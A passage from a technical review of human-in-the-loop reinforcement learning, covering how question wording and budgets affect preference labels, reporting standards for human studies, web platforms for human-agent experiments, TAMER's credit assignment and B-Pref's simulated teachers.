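| | Regret | 43 / 42 | Yes, p < 0.01 |
| Participants learned to calculate the number | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes, p < 0.01 |
| | Regret | 10 / 10 | Yes, p < 0.01 |
| Same lessons, then a different game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes, p < 0.01 |
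| | Regret | 10 / 10 | No |
| Only the wording of the question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | Slightly, p < 0.05 |
| | Regret | 9 / 9 | Slightly, not significant |

The first of these experiments is the best evidence that the screen matters. Nobody told the participants to use the number. It was simply there, and their choices shifted towards it. (This can't be a practical technique, because calculating the number requires the true reward, which the algorithm is supposed to be learning.)

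The wording experiment is closer to what happens by accident when two laboratories write their own questions. The control group read "Which path do you prefer?", and the other groups read "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?". The effects were small. In a later version, where tunnels sent the vehicle to random places, the researchers tried "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to draw attention to the points earned and to where the vehicle ended up. Choices did not shift significantly in that direction, but they did shift significantly towards regret, which shows that even researchers who study question wording can fail to predict the effect of a new wording.

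Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that fatigue contributed to the one clear failure in the table. Participants who learned to calculate regret and then had to learn a new game reported significantly more trouble concentrating than those who had learned partial return, which is easier to calculate. The researchers also point out that the control group already judged largely by regret, which left less room for improvement.

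These p-values come from tests on individual labels. Ten people who judge 50 pairs each produce 500 labels, but one person's 50 labels share that person's habits, so the results of the smaller experiments are less certain than they look. The first experiment's results are more certain because it had about 40 people per group. Labels that fit the formula better don't guarantee a better agent. When participants learned to judge by partial return, their choices fitted the formula better, but the rewards learned from those choices led to good behaviour less often than the control group's did.

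Ordinary instructions also influence people's judgments. Muslimani and Taylor asked 16 people to compare clips of an agent trying to swing up and balance a pole. They told participants to prefer the clip where the pole swung higher, and said that a pole spinning rapidly in circles was usually worse than one that barely moved. Kharyal and colleagues told people rating a robot arm that slow, controlled movements were better than fast, unstable ones. Such advice makes labels more consistent, and novices probably need it. But participants who follow it are partly applying the researchers' own ranking, so a team that leaves the advice out is running a different experiment.

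The evidence on expertise is thin. Muslimani and Taylor found no significant difference between participants with and without a computer science background, but only three of their 16 participants came from outside the field. On the simpler of the two pole tasks, agents trained by computer scientists averaged 642, while those trained by the other participants averaged 328 (p = 0.23). A gap that large could be luck or a serious problem for novices, and the study is too small to determine which.

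### Labels, clips and minutes

When researchers compare two methods, they usually give both the same feedback budget. This is fair only if they count the right thing. A comparison requires two clips and a rating requires one, as Kharyal and colleagues note, so a budget of 100 labels can mean quite different amounts of work:

| | 100 comparisons | 100 ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | 100 | 100 |
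| Clips watched, if none repeat | 200 | 100 |
| Footage, at 2 seconds per clip | 6 min 40 s | 3 min 20 s |
| Most information the labels could carry | 100 bits | 200 bits with 4 classes, 358 with 12 |

A bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer when both answers are equally likely. The last row assumes there are no ties and that people use every rating class equally often, which they don't.

Comparison methods use two clips for each label, so a budget measured in labels gives them twice as much viewing time as methods that label one clip at a time, while a budget measured in clips gives them half as many labels. Both budgets are reasonable, but a method can win under one and lose under the other. Kharyal and colleagues measured the budget in labels, which favored the comparison methods they were competing against. They simulated all the feedback, so their results don't show how long real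 people would have taken to give it.

Their study with real people used only ratings. Eight participants rated clips of a robot arm, a hopping robot or both, and each chose their own scale, with between 4 and 12 classes. They could add a class below the lowest if a worse clip turned up, and skip any clip they weren't sure about. A "3" could therefore be the top of one person's scale and a poor mark on another's, so averaging the raw numbers would make little sense.

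R4 avoids this problem because it uses only the order of each person's classes, whereas an older method, RbRL, has to set numerical boundaries between them. At every training step, R4 takes one clip from each class, ranks the clips by predicted return, and penalises the squared difference between the ranks and the person's ratings. Given the same human ratings, hopping robots trained with R4 had an average return of 1,410, against 724 with RbRL. One careless rating could have a lot of influence on R4, though, because some participants put only a single clip in a class, and that clip then appears in every training step.

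Label counts can also understate how much work people did. Participants in this study rated 159 clips of the arm, but the researchers trained on a random 100 of those ratings and published 100 as the label budget. Even the 159 excludes practice clips and skipped ones.

Human time is even harder to compare than the number of labels. The 700 comparisons that Christiano and colleagues collected per task took 35 to 58 minutes to answer. In Muslimani and Taylor's study, the budget on the harder task was 48 comparisons. Each participant trained two agents, which makes 96 comparisons if the budget applied to each agent. That comes to 192 two-second clips, or 6.4 minutes of footage, but the session lasted 60 to 90 minutes. It also included instructions, practice, replays and a survey, and the agent had to train between rounds of eight questions. Christiano and colleagues asked for about seven times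 as many comparisons as that, but may have taken less human time.

Researchers should therefore publish all three counts and say which one they held equal. If participants are paid by the hour, minutes matter most. If they work online and the agent trains overnight, waiting costs nothing, so the number of clips is a better guide.

### Many methods have never met an outsider

Some results can't settle which method works better with people, because nobody from outside the research team took part. Muslimani and Taylor reviewed 45 studies of learning from preferences published between 2012 and 2024, which they found by searching Google for three key phrases and following citations to two well-known papers. They left out purely theoretical work, research on language models, and papers available only as preprints. Their sample is reasonable but not exhaustive.

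One review reports that fewer than half of the studies it covers tested their algorithms on people other than the authors. Its table lists 22 studies (49%) that did and 23 that did not. One paper appears on both lists, so there are only 44 different papers. The share is 48% or 50% depending on where that paper belongs, so "about half" would be a safer summary.

Of the 22 studies with outside participants, only 41% included anyone who wasn't an expert, and none described the participants' backgrounds in enough detail. Four didn't report the number of participants, and the other 18 had between 4 and 143, with a median of 19.

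The "no" list also includes the papers that introduced PEBBLE, SURF, RUNE, MRN and QPA, the preference methods that serve as baselines in the R4 paper and in Muslimani and Taylor. Researchers in this area show that a new method works by beating older ones that had no outside human test when they were published. Simulated answers may be close enough to human ones to make up for the missing tests, but a reader can't assume that the rankings hold for people.

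### More seeds or more people?

A team with a limited budget has to decide whether to recruit more participants or run more seeds for each one. The following numbers are illustrative and don't come from any study. Suppose a method's normalised return varies between people with a standard deviation of 0.15, and between seeds for the same person with a standard deviation of 0.10. With $P$ people and $S$ seeds each, the standard error of the average is

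$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{0.15^2}{P} + \frac{0.10^2}{P \times S}}$$

Extra seeds shrink only the second term, while extra people shrink both.

| People | Seeds each | Training runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 | 40 | 0.055 |
| 8 | 50 | 400 | 0.053 |
| 12 | 1 | 12 | 0.052 |
| 32 | 5 | 160 | 0.028 |

Running ten times as many seeds per person barely improves precision. Twelve people with one seed each give a slightly more precise estimate than eight people with 50 seeds each, and they need 12 training runs instead of 400. Extra seeds would help more if results varied less between people than between seeds, so a team should estimate both spreads in a pilot study before choosing how many people and seeds to use.

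With these numbers, the two papers from the start of this section look much less different. If each used eight people and five seeds, the standard error of the gap between them is 0.055 × √2, or about 0.078. A gap of 0.10 is 1.3 standard errors, which often happens by chance. With 32 people each, the gap would be 2.6 standard errors, which would be worth taking seriously.

Having the same people work with both methods is often cheaper than recruiting more people, because a strict or careless judge then affects both scores. Muslimani and Taylor did this, though they call the design "between-subjects", which usually means that each person works with only one method. Sessions are longer, and people may be more practised or more tired when they reach the second method, so the order should vary from person to person. When the clips are fixed in advance, the researcher can also train both methods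 on the same answers, as Kharyal and colleagues did. That isn't possible when each agent's current behaviour determines which clips people see.

None of this helps if the participants don't represent the people the results are meant to apply to. Seven of the eight participants in the R4 study worked in computing or artificial intelligence. The formula gives the uncertainty only for people like those who took part, so it doesn't cover nurses or warehouse staff.

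### What a paper has to report

Another team can repeat a study only if the paper or its appendix gives the following:

- The task version, the code and every setting, for the older methods as well as the new one. Henderson and colleagues call this the most important step, and add that a rerun of an older method should match its original published performance.
- How many training runs the team did, and whether it left any out. Some papers that Henderson and colleagues discuss reported only the best few.
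- How many people started, how many the team excluded and why, what they knew about the field, and whether any of them were authors. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, for example, removed participants who failed checks of attention or understanding, and in most of their experiments recruited replacements. A team that keeps such people will get noisier labels.
- The exact instructions, the practice session and the question on the screen, word for word.
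- What the screen looked like and what people could do with it. Muslimani and Taylor showed two clips one after the other and allowed unlimited replays. With a single viewing, people would have had to judge the second clip against a memory of the first.
- Labels collected and labels used, clips watched, clip length, ties and skips, and minutes per person including waiting.
- What counted as one observation in each statistical test, and a separate score for every person and seed. In the R4 study, the published figures for the hopping robot match a test on six scores per method, one for each participant. Those for the arm match five, although seven people rated its clips.
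- The raw answers, with an anonymous code for each person.

The last item, data from each participant, is the easiest to neglect because averages take up less space and look tidier. Kharyal and colleagues released three files per participant: the clips as states and actions, the ratings on that person's own scale, and the true returns. Anyone who disagrees with their analysis can redo it without recruiting new participants.

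## What must an interface between people, agents and environments specify?

Researchers can publish each participant's answers only if their software recorded them and what was on the screen at the time. Gymnasium's `step` call has no standard field for most of this. It takes one action and returns one reward, with a field for extra information, and the environment does not change between calls.

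Suppose two people help to train the simulated car that has to rock its way out of a valley. At each step the car can push left, push right or coast, and the environment gives a reward of −1 until it reaches the top. Ana watches and presses one key for "good" and another for "bad". Ben can take the controls. The software now has to handle several things that `step` doesn't cover:

- Reward comes from two sources. If the environment gives −1 and Ana gives +1, a program that adds them stores 0, and nobody can recover the two numbers later.
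- Ana's feedback is late. By the time she presses a key, the car has taken several more actions.
- The agent may choose left while Ben pushes right. The learning algorithm needs to know which action moved the car.
- Ben may want to type "build up speed first", but most environments accept only numbers in a fixed format.
- The record has to show who did what, and what each person could see of the other's actions.
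- Ana has to consent before she starts, and she may withdraw a week later.

A programmer could put all of this in the slot for extra information, but two laboratories would use different names and units, so their data would be no easier to combine.

### A person between agent and environment

An early proposal, *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), puts a "protocol program" between the agent and the environment and leaves both unchanged. The agent sends its actions to this program as if to the environment. The program can consult a person, pass the action on or change it, and decide which observation and reward the agent gets back. It has no access to the agent's network or its estimates of future reward, so the same program can work with agents that learn in different ways.

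Abel and colleagues show that several older techniques are special cases of this scheme. In action pruning, the program blocks actions that a person has ruled out. In reward shaping, the program adds a term to the environment's reward before passing the total to the agent. The scheme also covers training in simulation, where the program connects the agent to a simulator before the real task. Their experiments were preliminary and used simple tasks, so the scheme is the main contribution.

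An agent can learn the wrong lesson if the program doesn't report that a person replaced its action. Suppose the agent chooses left, but Ben pushes right and the car gains speed. The agent credits "left" with the result and may push left in the same spot when Ben is no longer there. The program could instead block the agent's action, return the same observation with a penalty, and let the agent choose again. Or it could report the action that moved the car, but that helps only if the agent's code uses the report.

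The interface must also carry information from the agent to the person. *Improving Reinforcement Learning with Human Assistance* (Taylor, Nissen and colleagues, 2021) describes agents that ask for advice when they are uncertain. A program without access to the agent's internal state can't detect this uncertainty, so the interface needs an optional way for the agent to request advice.

The interface must also specify whether the program waits for a person's answer. If a protocol program waited half a second for Ana at every step of the walker task, an episode of 1,000 steps would take more than eight minutes and show only eight seconds of walking. If it didn't wait, her answer would arrive about 60 steps late.

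### SHARPIE's four channels

SHARPIE, the software framework from Aydın and colleagues, is the most explicit attempt at a general interface. It wraps an existing Gymnasium environment and connects it to a web page for participants, a database and the researcher's learning code. In a 2026 manuscript, Aydın and colleagues sort the ways a person can take part into four channels, and connect one well-known method to SHARPIE for each:

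| Channel | What the person does | Method and task | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | Exchanges instructions, questions or advice with the agent | SayCan, moving objects on a table top | 17 |
| Actions | Selects or overrides the agent's actions | DAgger, in Super Mario Bros | 65 |
| Environment | Acts alongside the agent in the same task | Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game | 29 |
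| Rewards | Sets or changes the reward | TAMER, with the car in the valley | 31 |

The channels can be combined, so Ana could use the rewards channel while Ben uses the actions channel. The environment channel is less clear. One summary in the manuscript describes it as modifying the environment, while the main text describes a person acting within it. Drawing a new maze for an agent is a very different job from walking through the maze with it. Comparisons don't fit the scheme neatly either, because "clip A is better" becomes a reward only after someone fits a reward model.

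The line counts are low because they cover only the code that routes inputs, outputs and images. They exclude the learning algorithm, the environment, comments, blank lines and five or six database entries per experiment. For DAgger, the manuscript gives 43 lines in one sentence and 65 in another. Much of that code converts an environment written for an old version of Gym and translates key presses into the game's codes for combined buttons. The platform's developers wrote the counted code, so a newcomer would probably need longer.

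The manuscript calls the four cases replications but reports no participant results for any of them. The cases show that SHARPIE can carry the signals each method needs. In the Overcooked case, the original trained agents rely on outdated code, and Aydın and colleagues say that fully repeating the study would require access to those agents. Their 2025 paper listed eight use cases, but the four cases include neither of the two about conflicting objectives, such as villagers and dam operators agreeing on how much water to release.

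SHARPIE's database defines some of what a shared standard would need. Each participant's entry holds the time they agreed to take part, the time they withdrew (if they did), and a link to the consent text they saw. Participants link to sessions, sessions to episodes, and episodes to a record of every step, with the state, action, reward and a timestamp. If a participant withdraws, the researcher can find their sessions and retrain without that data. An experiment's entry also has a target frame rate and a `wait_for_inputs` setting, which strongly affects timing. However, each step has only one timestamp, with no separate fields for when a person saw the image or pressed a key. Researchers could add these times to the free-form fields, but they would have to invent their own names for them.

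The publication record is thin. *Towards an Experimentation Platform for Hybrid Human-AI Sequential Decision-Making* (Aydin, Godin-Dubois and colleagues, 2025) is a three-page description in the proceedings of a conference on hybrid intelligence, and it doesn't include the four cases or any performance tests. The longer manuscript was under anonymous review for the 2026 Reinforcement Learning Conference, and it is unclear whether the conference accepted it. A co-author's publication list still marked the 2025 preprint by Aydın and colleagues as non-refereed in May 2026, but this doesn't settle whether the manuscript was accepted.

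### One late key press

TAMER shows why those missing times matter. Suppose the car takes an action every 0.15 seconds, and its second action, from 0.15 to 0.30 seconds, pushes it the wrong way. Ana notices and presses "bad". The browser sends the press to the server, SHARPIE passes it to the rewards channel, and the learning algorithm receives −1 with no indication of which action Ana meant.

TAMER handles this with a probability density for the delay between an action and the feedback on it, as *Improving Interactive Reinforcement Agent Planning with Human Demonstration* (2019) explains. If action $i$ lasted from $b_i$ to $e_i$ and the press came at time $t$, its share of the credit is

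$$c_i = \int_{t-e_i}^{t-b_i} f(x)\,dx$$

where $f(x)$ is the density of a delay of $x$ seconds. Take Knox and Stone's range for the car and assume that any delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds is equally likely. If the press reaches the server at 0.75 seconds, the credit falls on actions that took place between 0.15 and 0.55 seconds.

Now suppose that Ana is on another continent. The picture reaches her 0.1 seconds late and her press takes another 0.1 seconds to get back, so it arrives at 0.95 seconds. If the car keeps moving in the meantime, the shares change:

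| Action | When it ran (seconds) | Share without network delay | Share with 0.2 s network delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (the mistake) | 0.15–0.30 | 0.375 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.30–0.45 | 0.375 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.45–0.60 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| 5 | 0.60–0.75 | 0 | 0.375 |

The mistake now gets no blame at all. If action 5 was the correction, the algorithm punishes the correction.

To fix this, the browser can record which step was on the screen when Ana pressed the key and how long it had been there. The server then calculates the delay from what she saw, so network delay doesn't affect the result. The two computers' clocks don't have to agree, because both times come from the browser. The delay still includes Ana's reaction time, which timestamps can't remove and which differs from person to person.

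The shares still don't determine what the algorithm learns. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* describes two ways of using them, and later systems added others. Take the case without network delay, and suppose that the model currently predicts 0 for every action:

- In one of the versions in *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021), the model's predictions for actions 2, 3 and 4, weighted by their shares, should add up to −1. A prediction of −1 for each action would satisfy this, but so would −2.67 for action 2 and 0 for the others.
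- In the other version, each action gets its own share of the press as a target: −0.375, −0.375 and −0.25. If Ana presses again, the targets add up.
- *Deep TAMER* (2017), which uses a neural network, compares each action separately with the full press. All three predictions move towards −1, and the shares determine how much each error counts. It also stores the feedback and learns from it repeatedly.
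- CREW, a platform from Duke University, uses a variant that treats every action inside the time window equally. Zhang, Ji and Chen (2024), in *CREW*, use the window only to select the actions.

The same press can therefore give action 4 a target of −0.25 or −1. If a laboratory stores only the reward its own algorithm calculated, nobody else can try another credit rule on the data. The interface should store the raw press and its times, and leave the credit rule to the algorithm.

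In CREW's study of 50 participants, people who did better on a reflex test tended to train better agents in a fast game of hide-and-seek. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these participants' feedback landed closer to the relevant actions. This is only weak evidence that reaction time matters, because the study compared five tests with results on three games. If those 15 correlations were independent, there would be about an even chance of at least one looking significant at the 5% level even if none of the tests mattered.

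### How many people, and how far away?

A platform also has to keep up with its participants. Aydın and colleagues tested SHARPIE with simulated participants who all acted in one shared environment, which did nothing except return a small random picture. The target was 30 frames per second:

| Simulated participants | Frames per second | Median round trip | Slowest 5% took at least |
|---|---|---|---|
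| 1 | 32.5 | 20.1 ms | 22.5 ms |
| 50 | 29.7 | 19.9 ms | 59.3 ms |
| 100 | 23.0 | 27.9 ms | 71.3 ms |
| 250 | 10.6 | 68.7 ms | 130.1 ms |

The manuscript reports nominal performance up to 100 participants, with a frame rate close to 30 and almost no change in the median round trip. But in the table, the frame rate at 100 participants is 29% lower than with one, and the median round trip is 39% longer. The description fits 50 participants better, though even then the slowest responses take more than twice as long.

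These are demanding conditions, since few studies put 100 people in the same environment. For separate sessions, the developers suggest running more servers. The test was lenient in other ways, because the participants ran on the same machine as the server and the environment did no real work. A similar test with 250 agents showed no slowdown, but the agents chose their actions at random, which takes almost no computation. Picture size matters too. SHARPIE managed 30 frames per second with pictures of 256 by 256 pixels, which is enough for an Atari screen, but only 12 at 512 by 512. (The manuscript says in one place that SHARPIE compresses large data, and in another that it doesn't yet compress images.)

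Distance affects the frame rate more than the number of participants does. With one participant and an artificial network delay, SHARPIE ran at 33 frames per second on a local network, 27 within a country, 15 within a continent and 4.6 worldwide. The worldwide median round trip was 209 milliseconds, and one frame per round trip would give 4.8 frames per second. This suggests that SHARPIE waits for the participant's reply before it advances the environment.

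Waiting avoids the misplaced credit in Ana's case, but it changes the task. A game built for 30 frames per second would run at about a seventh of its normal speed for someone on another continent. That person has far more time to think about each action than a participant nearby, so a laboratory that recruits worldwide may find differences between people that are caused by their internet connections. Aydın and colleagues acknowledge that long-distance sessions suit experiments with less strict timing. A study should at least report the frame rate each person experienced.

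### Four other platforms

Other groups have made different choices about who can take part and where the environment runs. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (McDonald and Gonzalez, 2026) introduces the Multi-User Gymnasium (MUG), shown in the last row, alongside CoGrid, a library for building grid-based tasks.

| Platform | Who takes part | What people can do | Where the environment runs |
|---|---|---|---|
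| HIPPO Gym | One person, one agent | Demonstrate, press "good" or "bad", click on the picture, change the speed | A server, usually a temporary one for each participant |
| CREW | Many people and agents | Play, watch and give feedback, take over | A central server, with a client program for each participant |
| NiceWebRL | One person, or a pair in a shared task | Act, answer questions, ask a language model for help | A server that sends possible next pictures to the browser |
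| MUG | Many people and agents | Play, answer surveys | A server or the participants' browsers |

HIPPO Gym came from Taylor's laboratory at the University of Alberta. The server sends its web page a list of the inputs and displays to show, so a researcher can run a new experiment without writing browser code. When a participant arrives, the system starts a cloud server for that person and deletes it afterwards, which keeps costs down and prevents one session from slowing another. HIPPO Gym includes working examples of TAMER and COACH. The page can also show a bar indicating how much more feedback the participant can give.

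CREW uses the Unity game engine and gives each participant a role. A Player controls a character, a Viewer watches and gives feedback, and a Server monitors the session. Viewers can give continuous feedback by hovering the mouse over a scale instead of occasionally pressing a key. CREW can also record eye movements, brain activity and heart signals and align them in time. In the benchmark study, each of the 50 participants took about 40 minutes, and parallel sessions let the team finish within a week. According to Zhang and colleagues, the original test of Deep TAMER used nine people and one game.

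*NiceWebRL* (Carvalho, Goddla and colleagues, 2025) deals with network delay by having the server work out the result of each action a person could take next and send all the resulting pictures in advance. When the person presses a key, the browser immediately shows the right picture. The browser also records when the picture appeared and when the person acted, and sends the server both times, which were the information needed for Ana's late key press.

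The method needs environments written in JAX, a Python library for fast numerical computing. It also needs a short list of actions, because it prepares a picture for each possible action at every step. An Atari game with 18 joystick actions needs 18 pictures per step. The walker would need 729 if each of its six hinges had only three torque settings. Its real torques are continuous, so the method fails. Carvalho and colleagues suggest predicting which actions are likely and preparing pictures only for those.

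MUG can move the whole environment into the participant's browser, so a person playing alone doesn't have to wait for the server. For two people playing together, MUG adds a technique from online fighting games. Each browser runs its own copy of the game, applies its own player's actions at once, and predicts that the other player will repeat their last action. Suppose Ben's browser predicts that Ana is still moving left, but three frames later it receives her actual action, which was to move up. It goes back three frames, replays them with the correct action, and shows the corrected picture. For this to work, the environment must give the same result from the same random seed. It also needs two extra calls, `get_state` and `set_state`, to save and restore its exact state.

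McDonald and Gonzalez tested MUG with people in Overcooked and a volleyball game, running the environment on the server in every study. These studies show that MUG can recruit, pair and record participants, but they don't test the browser version with people on slow connections. For volleyball, McDonald and Gonzalez also excluded people whose connections were too slow, which was sensible but left out some of the people the browser version is meant to help.

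These studies show why logging has to cover more than key presses. In the Overcooked study with an artificial partner, the researchers kept 23 of the 29 people they recruited, dropping those who did nothing at least 97.5% of the time or who left the page for 90% of an episode. Without a record of whether the page was open, a researcher can't tell a participant who is waiting patiently from one who has left. TAMER has the same problem, since a long silence from Ana might mean she is satisfied, undecided or absent.

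MUG doesn't yet support chat or preference questions. SHARPIE supports a wider range of roles but can't hide network delay, so neither can simply replace the other. The published comparison tables by Zhang and colleagues and by McDonald and Gonzalez need some care, because each group chose which features to list and credits its own platform with all of them.

### Why hasn't one become the standard?

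In two of the newest platform papers, Aydın and colleagues describe a field that relies on tools made for individual studies, and McDonald and Gonzalez say researchers often rebuild networking, web pages and data collection from scratch. Both groups have a platform to promote, but the growing number of platforms supports their claim that researchers still build their own software.

There is little evidence of independent use of these platforms. Carvalho and colleagues present two research projects that used NiceWebRL, and Carvalho is an author of both. Zhang and colleagues cite one example of later work with CREW, by Ji, who helped build it. The cases for SHARPIE and MUG come from their own developers. This is normal for papers that introduce software, and others may have adopted the platforms later. To find out, someone would have to count studies by unconnected groups and check whether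 the developers still answer questions and fix faults.

SHARPIE has online documentation, and its website offers four experiments to try, though three involve no learning. The documentation and experiments make it easy to see what the software does, but they are little evidence of whether other laboratories rely on it.

Maintenance is a clearer problem. McDonald and Gonzalez report that the CrowdPlay project, a platform for collecting demonstrations in Atari games, closed in 2025. Earlier attempts to add several agents to Minigrid, a popular set of grid tasks, have no maintainers or documentation, they add. SHARPIE's developers ran into an outdated version of Gym in one of their four cases and outdated agent code in another. They also say that earlier platforms had trouble with support, citing HIPPO Gym. Taylor and colleagues had planned for part of this risk. Their laboratory hosts the web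 page, but anyone can copy the code if the page disappears.

A platform for experiments with people has more parts that can break than Gym did. It may depend on a browser, a database, a cloud company, a recruitment service, a game engine and several Python libraries, all of which change on their own schedules. A student can build the first version for a paper, but keeping it working for ten years takes further work that leads to few publications.

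Researchers have shared tasks more readily than platforms. SHARPIE, NiceWebRL and MUG all run some form of Overcooked, and CoGrid reimplements one of the game's kitchens. Using the same task makes results easier to compare, as long as the versions behave the same way, but each team has still built its own connection between the person and the game.

These problems favour a small core that several platforms could share. It could keep `step` as it is and add a common record for everything a person does:

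| What to record | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| An anonymous code for the person, their role, and the consent they gave | The researcher can't find and remove one person's data |
| The step on the screen, when it appeared, and when the person responded | The algorithm blames the wrong action |
| The raw key press, text or action | Nobody can try a different way of assigning credit |
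| The action the agent chose and the action the environment carried out | The agent takes credit for what a person did |
| The environment's reward and the person's reward, kept apart | Nobody can separate them later |
| Whether the environment waited, and how fast it ran | A slow connection looks like a difference in skill |

Platforms already collect much of this. NiceWebRL collects response times, and SHARPIE collects consent and withdrawal dates. If both could export records in the same format, a laboratory could switch platforms without losing its data, and the data would remain readable after a platform closed. A free-form field could hold data that only a few studies need, such as eye movements.

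However, a shared record wouldn't save a new researcher much work. Gym gave its users a collection of tasks from the first day, whereas a record format becomes useful only when other people publish data in it. Most researchers want a working web page, a waiting room, a consent form and a way to pay participants. Taylor and colleagues note that few machine learning researchers have much experience with human studies, which is a good reason to offer them a complete package. It would probably be best for several platforms to compete on these services but use the same record format.

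Even a small record would need version numbers, because MUG can briefly show Ben a predicted scene before correcting it. If he presses "bad" during those frames, he is judging something that never happened in the official game. A record with only the step number would attach his judgement to a scene he didn't see.

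## Can simulated people stand in for real ones?

Most researchers who develop preference methods use a program called a simulated teacher, rather than a person, to answer their questions, so they don't need a web page or a consent form. The simulated teacher looks up the task's true reward for both clips and usually picks the clip with the higher total.

Simulating people saves a great deal of work. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) collected about 280,000 answers from 2,033 people for *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, which compared human and simulated labels on three simple tasks with one learning method. A program can produce that many answers almost instantly and at almost no cost. Other laboratories can also get the same answers by running the program with the same random seed, which isn't possible with human participants.

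Knowing the true reward may be an even stronger reason to use simulated people than their lower cost. Lee and colleagues point out that researchers have no access to a real person's reward function, so they can't calculate how well an agent has met that person's wishes. When a formula supplies the labels, researchers can also use it to score the agent.

The practice is still common. Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2026), in *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery*, simulate feedback to make their experiments easier to run and reproduce. In their method, people label behaviour with categories such as "running" or "kicking the ball" instead of comparing examples, partly because categorising takes little effort. Experiments with a simulated teacher can test whether these labels help an agent learn, but not whether people find them easier to give than comparisons.

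### One query, six teachers

B-Pref has six simulated teachers, and all of them run the same short program with different settings. Given two segments, the program does the following:

1. It adds up the true reward in each segment. If even the higher total is below a skip threshold, it discards the query.
2. If the two totals differ by less than an equality threshold, it answers "tie".
3. Otherwise it chooses a segment at random, with probabilities that depend on the rewards.
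4. With probability $\epsilon$, it swaps the answer.

Step 3 uses the Bradley-Terry formula with two extra settings:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{\beta G_A}}{e^{\beta G_A} + e^{\beta G_B}}, \qquad G = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\, r_t$$

$H$ is the number of steps in a segment and $r_t$ is the true reward at step $t$. If $\gamma$ is below 1, early steps count for less than late ones. The constant $\beta$ sets how closely the teacher follows the totals. At 0, the teacher chooses between the segments at random with equal probability, and as $\beta$ goes to infinity, it always picks the one with the higher total.

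In this example, segments A and B have two steps each. Segment A has rewards of 3 and 1, for a total of 4, and segment B has rewards of 1 and 2.9, for a total of 3.9. The thresholds in the table are chosen for this example.

| Teacher | How it differs from the oracle | Its answer |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | | A |
| Stochastic | $\beta = 1$ | A with probability 0.525 |
| Mistake | $\epsilon = 0.1$ | A with probability 0.9 |
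| Myopic | $\gamma = 0.9$ | B |
| Equal | Equality threshold of 0.2 | Tie |
| Skip | Skip threshold of 5 | None; it discards the query |

The stochastic teacher's 0.525 is 1 / (1 + e^−0.1). The myopic teacher multiplies the first reward in each segment by 0.9, so A totals 3.7 and B totals 3.8. The teachers can therefore give every answer the format allows for the same pair of clips, and B-Pref treats all of these answers as plausible human behaviour.

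The stochastic and mistaken teachers make errors on different pairs. If two segments had total rewards of 9 and 4, the stochastic teacher would pick the better one 99.3% of the time. The mistaken teacher would still pick the wrong one 10% of the time, because its error rate doesn't depend on the gap between the totals.

The same settings also have different effects on different tasks. If a designer multiplied every reward by 10, the stochastic teacher would pick A with probability 0.73 instead of 0.525, even though the behaviour was the same. Lee and colleagues avoid this problem for the Equal and Skip teachers by setting the thresholds at a tenth of what the current agent earns in an average segment. An agent that earns 400 in a 1,000-step episode earns about 20 in a 50-step segment, so the threshold is 2, and it rises as the agent improves. The myopic teacher's setting of 0.9 is more extreme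 than it looks. In a 50-step segment, the last ten steps carry about 65% of the weight, and the first step has less than 1% of the last step's weight.

(The paper's appendix gives the mistaken teacher an error rate of 0, where the main text has 0.1. This is presumably a misprint, but anyone who copied it would run the oracle twice.)

### PEBBLE against PrefPPO

Lee and colleagues used the six teachers to compare two methods. PrefPPO is their version of the 2017 method from Christiano and colleagues, with PPO as the learning algorithm. It trains the policy on recent behaviour and then discards that behaviour. PEBBLE keeps everything the agent has done and recalculates the stored rewards whenever the reward model changes.

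PEBBLE also starts with a period without a teacher, during which the agent earns reward for reaching states unlike those it has already visited. This helps because an untrained agent mostly moves aimlessly, and comparing two clips of that gives the reward model very little information. To make the comparison with PrefPPO fair, Lee and colleagues gave it the same warm-up. Both methods also chose queries the same way, and the researchers tuned each one separately for each task.

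In two of the four tasks, a two-legged walker or a four-legged robot had to walk. In the other two, a robot arm had to press a button or sweep an object into place. The agents received numbers describing the robot's state, not pictures. Lee and colleagues scored the walking tasks by normalised return and the arm tasks by success rate, and reported the interquartile mean of ten runs.

Testing two methods on four tasks with six teachers, ten times each, takes 480 training runs. If each run needed 1,000 human answers and each answer took four seconds, people would spend about 530 hours answering.

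PEBBLE did better in most comparisons, with its largest leads on the arm tasks. Both methods did fairly well with the oracle, Equal and Skip teachers, and often did badly with the mistaken and stochastic ones. Christiano and colleagues' 10% correction for random answers hardly helped.

On the four-legged robot, the Equal and Skip teachers produced better agents than the oracle did. The worked query may show why. The oracle's label records that A won but not that the gap was only 0.1, so the reward model learns to give different scores to two nearly equal clips, whereas a tie label would train it to give them similar scores.

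Lee and colleagues also used the benchmark to test parts of PEBBLE. On the four-legged robot, asking about the pairs where the reward model's predictions were least certain worked better than asking about random pairs, even though more of the answers were ties. Asking more of the questions early or late in training brought no large gain on most tasks. Effects this small would be very hard to detect with a different group of people in each run.

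Simulated answers take no human time, which also encourages researchers to use more of them than people could supply. B-Pref allows PEBBLE up to 20,000 comparisons per run on the arm tasks. A person taking three to five seconds per comparison would need 17 to 28 hours to make that many.

### A different teacher can change the ranking

Many later methods aimed to learn more from fewer labels, and their developers mostly tested them with an oracle. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) tested several of them with less reliable teachers and introduced a method of the same name. The method builds on PEBBLE and compares each label with the reward model's prediction. It ignores labels to which the model assigns a low probability, but reverses those with a probability below one in a thousand.

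These are average returns on the walker for PEBBLE, RIME and MRN, one of the methods designed to need few labels:

| Teacher | PEBBLE | MRN | RIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 877 | 914 | 959 |
| Equal | 931 | 943 | 955 |
| Skip | 904 | 920 | 951 |
| Myopic | 763 | 882 | 952 |
| Mistake (average over five error rates, up to 30%) | 692 | 537 | 838 |

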